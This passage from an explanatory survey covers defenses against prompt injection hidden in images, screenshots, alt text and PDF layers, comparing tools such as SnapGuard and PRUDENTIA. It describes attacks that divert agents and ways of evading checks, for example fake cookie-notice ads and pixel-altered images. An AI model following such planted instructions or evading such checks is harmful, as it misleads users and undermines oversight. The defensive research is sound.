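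The adaptive attacks used only AgentDojo's banking tasks, so the two halves of the table are not directly comparable. Still, the fixed attacks almost never succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, while nearly all the adaptive attacks delivered as text did. Pictionary protected Haiku well but hardly helped Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The percentages for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are consistent with a test of 42 cases, in which case each improvement would be a single case.

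Zhang and colleagues think the gap exists because developers mainly use typed text to teach models to follow instructions. When the researchers trained three open models on harmless instructions in pictures, attacks through pictures succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often. Pictionary could therefore become less effective as developers train models to work from screenshots.

Pictionary does not protect against instructions that are already in an image, and it does not correct false information, such as a false departure time. It also differs from a shared rendering because it draws the extracted text, not the page. A sentence hidden on the page would therefore appear in Pictionary's picture as ordinary black letters, and a user who saw the picture could notice it.

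### Comparing versions

Software can also render an image on several backgrounds, as AlphaDog's detector does, or at several sizes, as in the ScaleGuard test by Zhao and colleagues, and compare the results. It can compare a PDF's page image with its extracted text, perhaps only for files that a scanner has flagged, or compare a screenshot with the web page's code.

The hard part is deciding which differences matter. "22:40" and "23:40" differ by one character, but a passenger who relies on the wrong time could miss the bus. The alt text "Timetable for route 12" shares few words with the timetable but is harmless. A useful comparison would therefore look for conflicts in details such as times, names, amounts and the word "not", instead of counting changed pixels or words.

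*The Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes a browser tool that reads a page's text along with its display style to find text that is in the page's code but invisible to people. The prototype focuses on opacity and font size and does not calculate colour contrast, so it would probably miss text in almost the same colour as the background, as in Brave's demonstration on the Comet browser.

A comparison can fail if the attacker controls both versions. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues tested this in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) with an agent that plans its actions before it sees the screen and then uses a VLM to find buttons. They assumed an attacker who knows the agent's task and tools and can buy advertising space. The attacker's advertisement imitated a cookie notice, which the agent would try to close.

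One safeguard had another model check the chosen button against the page code. It caught the fake notice in a format that always includes the word "Advertisement" in the code, but missed it in a format where the advertiser supplies the code. The other safeguard had a second VLM check the screenshot, but this model had trouble telling fake notices from real ones without disrupting ordinary tasks. Advertisements with altered pixels evaded this check even at a strict setting that caused many false alarms.

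The test compared detection with false alarms using only ten runs of the cookie attack and 17 harmless tasks. Checking with a second VLM raised the agent's token use from 1.88 to 6.57 times that of an undefended agent.

Comparing a web page's screenshot with its HTML can reveal an instruction that is in only one of them, but not one that is in both. To measure how well such comparisons work, researchers need to know which version contains the planted text. *WARD* (2026), a guard for web agents, uses a model to check separately whether each planted instruction is in the screenshot and in the HTML.

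### SnapGuard

A detector can also look for signs of an attack in the screenshot alone. *SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) combines two checks that need little compute. The first measures how much edge strength varies across the screenshot, because the malicious examples in the study were unusually smooth. The second runs OCR on the screenshot and on a copy with its near-white areas inverted, then searches the combined text for requests for clicks or passwords, invitations to follow a link, and attempts to override the user's task.

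The SnapGuard evaluation used 948 harmless samples and 2,185 malicious ones from eight published attacks. The harmless samples were either screenshots or individual images with text drawn into them. The table compares SnapGuard with two alternatives. One of them, JailGuard, makes slightly altered copies of an input and raises an alarm if a model's answers to them differ.

| | SnapGuard | GPT-4o, asked to find attacks | JailGuard |
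|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless images flagged | 4% | 0% | 54% |
| Harmless screenshots flagged | 14% | 0% | 2% |
| Attacks found, average of eight types | 66% | 55% | 8% |
| Attacks found, worst type | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| Time per image | 1.81 s | 14.50 s | 6.12 s |

Du and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.75 for SnapGuard and 0.71 for GPT-4o. SnapGuard leads because GPT-4o detected at most 4% of attacks in each of the three types that alter pixels. For the other five types, GPT-4o detected 80% to 93% and SnapGuard 70% to 82%. A service worried mainly about readable instructions might prefer GPT-4o for its lower false alarm rate, if it could accept slower detection.

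Comparing a model's answers across altered copies of an image can fail to separate malicious images from harmless ones. JailGuard, which uses this method, flagged 45% of the malicious images and 54% of the harmless ones when tested on attacks through individual images.

The inverted copy helps with some faint writing. SnapGuard inverts only pixels brighter than 240, so pale grey letters (230) on white (255) become pale grey on black, and the difference grows from 25 levels to 230. Inversion would not increase the contrast of the near-white letters (250) in the study by Cheng and colleagues, because SnapGuard would invert both the letters and their background, to 5 and 0, leaving the difference at 5. Without the inverted copy, SnapGuard's average detection rate fell from 66% to 57%.

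SnapGuard's performance held up when Du and colleagues added random noise, but they left testing it against attackers who know how it works to future work. Such attackers could use wording that its search patterns don't cover. A forged notice that route 12 no longer runs might also go undetected, since it contains no request.

### Labelling each piece of text

An application can label each piece of text it gives the model with its source, for example "OCR text from the picture", "alt text from the web page" or "caption from the file's metadata". In experiments by Hua and colleagues, such labels helped some models tell a caption from a picture. The structure of a web page may give similar clues. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* found that models obeyed instructions planted in web pages up to 8% of the time when given the pages as plain text, and 0.2%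 to 1.1% of the time when the pages' structure was kept.

Written labels are easy to forge, because planted text can include its own labels. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model also has no fixed grammar that enforces the boundaries between labelled passages.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) therefore keeps the labels outside the model. In its agent, PRUDENTIA, ordinary program code marks each piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from both counts as untrusted. The planning model receives a placeholder in place of untrusted text and can pass that text to a separate, isolated model for processing. If the planning model opens the text itself, the code requires the user's approval for later actions with consequences, such as clicks.

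PRUDENTIA was tested on WASP, a benchmark with simulated Reddit and GitLab sites. In the accessibility tree, users' posts were marked as untrusted and the site's own buttons as trusted. Planted instructions diverted an ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and site, but never diverted PRUDENTIA.

This zero follows from the design, since the planning model never received the planted text. It also depended on the tasks, because the agent could post a comment or upvote a post without reading what other users had written. A task such as summarising a post and acting on it would require the agent to use the untrusted text.

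A trust label also doesn't guarantee that a statement is true. The fridge's badge ("Energy class C") and its alt text ("Energy class A") both come from the shop, so they could have the same trust label even though they can't both be right.

### Letting the model report a conflict

An application's answer format should let the model give both readings with their sources, or decline to answer when the evidence doesn't show which is correct. Most VLMs did not decline when given the illegible Uruguayan microfilm, so an application should not rely on the model alone to detect problems. If a comparison program has found two departure times, it can put both in the prompt with their sources, so the model only has to report them. None of the studies above tested how much this would help.

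### Confirmation before an action

According to Trail of Bits, the strongest defence is to require the user's approval before a sensitive action. This can work even when every earlier check has failed. An agent about to buy a ticket for the 23:40 bus would show the user the time, the part of the timetable it relied on and any conflicting value. Approval doesn't protect a passenger who only asks for the time, because the agent takes no action that the passenger could approve or reject.

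Asking users for approval too often weakens the protection, because they start to approve requests without reading them. On WASP, where the tasks were to comment or upvote, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed an average of 1.00 to 3.65 approvals per task, while PRUDENTIA needed none. On AgentDojo, which has more varied tasks, PRUDENTIA with OpenAI's o3-mini model completed 59.1% of tasks without any approval, compared with 24.3% for the agent that always asked.

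PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to approve a source instead of each action. In Kolluri and colleagues' example, the user could approve once an email that lists ten tasks, instead of approving each task. This is risky if the email contains text that the user can't see, because the approval would cover the hidden text too. The user should see the same version that the model will read. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of approval requests to future work, but suggest that the requests show where the data came from.

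### Measures and channels

| Channel | Shared rendering | Comparing versions | Source labels | Reporting a conflict | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Removes the difference | Several backgrounds can reveal it | No help | Only if the model gets both versions | Helps if the user sees the model's version |
| Resizing | Removes the difference | Several sizes can reveal it | No help | Only if the model gets both versions | Helps if the user sees the model's version |
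| Orientation tag | Removes the difference | Versions with and without the tag can reveal it | No help | Only if the model gets both versions | Helps if the user sees the model's version |
| Faint or shaded writing | No help | Changing contrast or size reveals some | Can mark it as untrusted | Only if the model reads it | Can stop an action it asks for |
| OCR errors | No help | Picture against OCR text | Identify the OCR text | If the model reads the picture correctly | Helps if the user sees the picture |
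| PDF text layer | Removes it if the model gets only page images | Page image against extracted text | Identify the extracted text | If the model gets both | Helps if the user sees the page |
| Dates and captions in metadata | No help if the application adds them as text | Can reveal conflicting copies | Identify the field | If something in the input contradicts them | Helps if the user knows the facts |
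| Alt text | Removes it if the model gets only a screenshot | Picture against alt text | Identify the alt text | If the model gets both | Helps if the user gets both readings |

### Why most alarms would be false

A difference is not proof of an attack. A check that looks for differences can also flag a transparent logo, a linked image with the alt text "Home" or an old OCR layer. If attacks are rare, even a fairly accurate check would mostly flag harmless files like these.

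Suppose one image in 10,000 is manipulated, and a check catches 95% of manipulated images but also flags 2% of harmless ones. These figures are invented. For a million images, the result would be:

| | Images | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 19,998 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 20,093 |

Only about one alarm in 211 is real. For half the alarms to be real, the check would have to flag no more than about one harmless image in 10,500. Adding a second check with the same accuracy would leave about 90 real alarms and 400 false ones, but only if the two checks made unrelated mistakes, and the same harmless logo might well trigger both.

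The share of a detector's alarms that are real depends on how many of the images it checks are malicious. About 70% of the samples in SnapGuard's test were malicious, so at its average detection rate of 66% and false-alarm rate of 9%, roughly 94% of alarms would be real. If one image in 10,000 were malicious, about one alarm in 1,365 would be real at the same rates.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* measured how rare planted instructions are in web pages, though not in images. It searched 1.2 billion URLs and confirmed instructions aimed at AI models on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. It looked for a list of known phrases, so it would have missed instructions worded differently. Across this search and two smaller sources, only 15,387 of 31,206 matches were real instructions. The others came from harmless text such as tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection.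 Many of the real instructions were defensive, with about 4,000 meant to protect a site's data and 3,000 meant to identify bots.

Most alarms would be false, so a service should usually try another rendering, report both readings or ask for confirmation when a file is flagged. In the invented example, blocking every flagged file would reject 19,998 harmless images to stop 95 manipulated ones.

### What accessibility loses

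A service can avoid many conflicts by discarding alt text and text layers, but this also removes useful information. Foerster and colleagues found that page code was a valuable second source for their agent, partly because it exposed small elements that are easy to overlook in a screenshot. Models are also less likely to get every character right when they have to read text from a picture, and in programming one wrong character can ruin an edit. With Pictionary, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 9 percentage points fewer programming tasks and GPT-5.4 mini solved 10 points fewer, although Kimi-K2.6 did as well as it had without Pictionary.

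The loss can be greater for blind people. If a service replaces a PDF with page images, a screen reader has no text to read until someone runs OCR, which may add errors. The service can avoid this by giving the images only to the model and leaving the user's file unchanged.

An agent that keeps the alt text as a labelled source can explain to a blind customer why the rating shown on the badge differs from the one their screen reader reads aloud. When the agent asks the customer to confirm the rating, it should give both readings as text, because the customer can't check a picture of the badge.

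Strict filters could also make websites less accessible. If agents distrusted every image whose alt text didn't describe its appearance, the bus company might change its logo's alt text from "Home" to "Red bus", and blind passengers would no longer know where the link goes.
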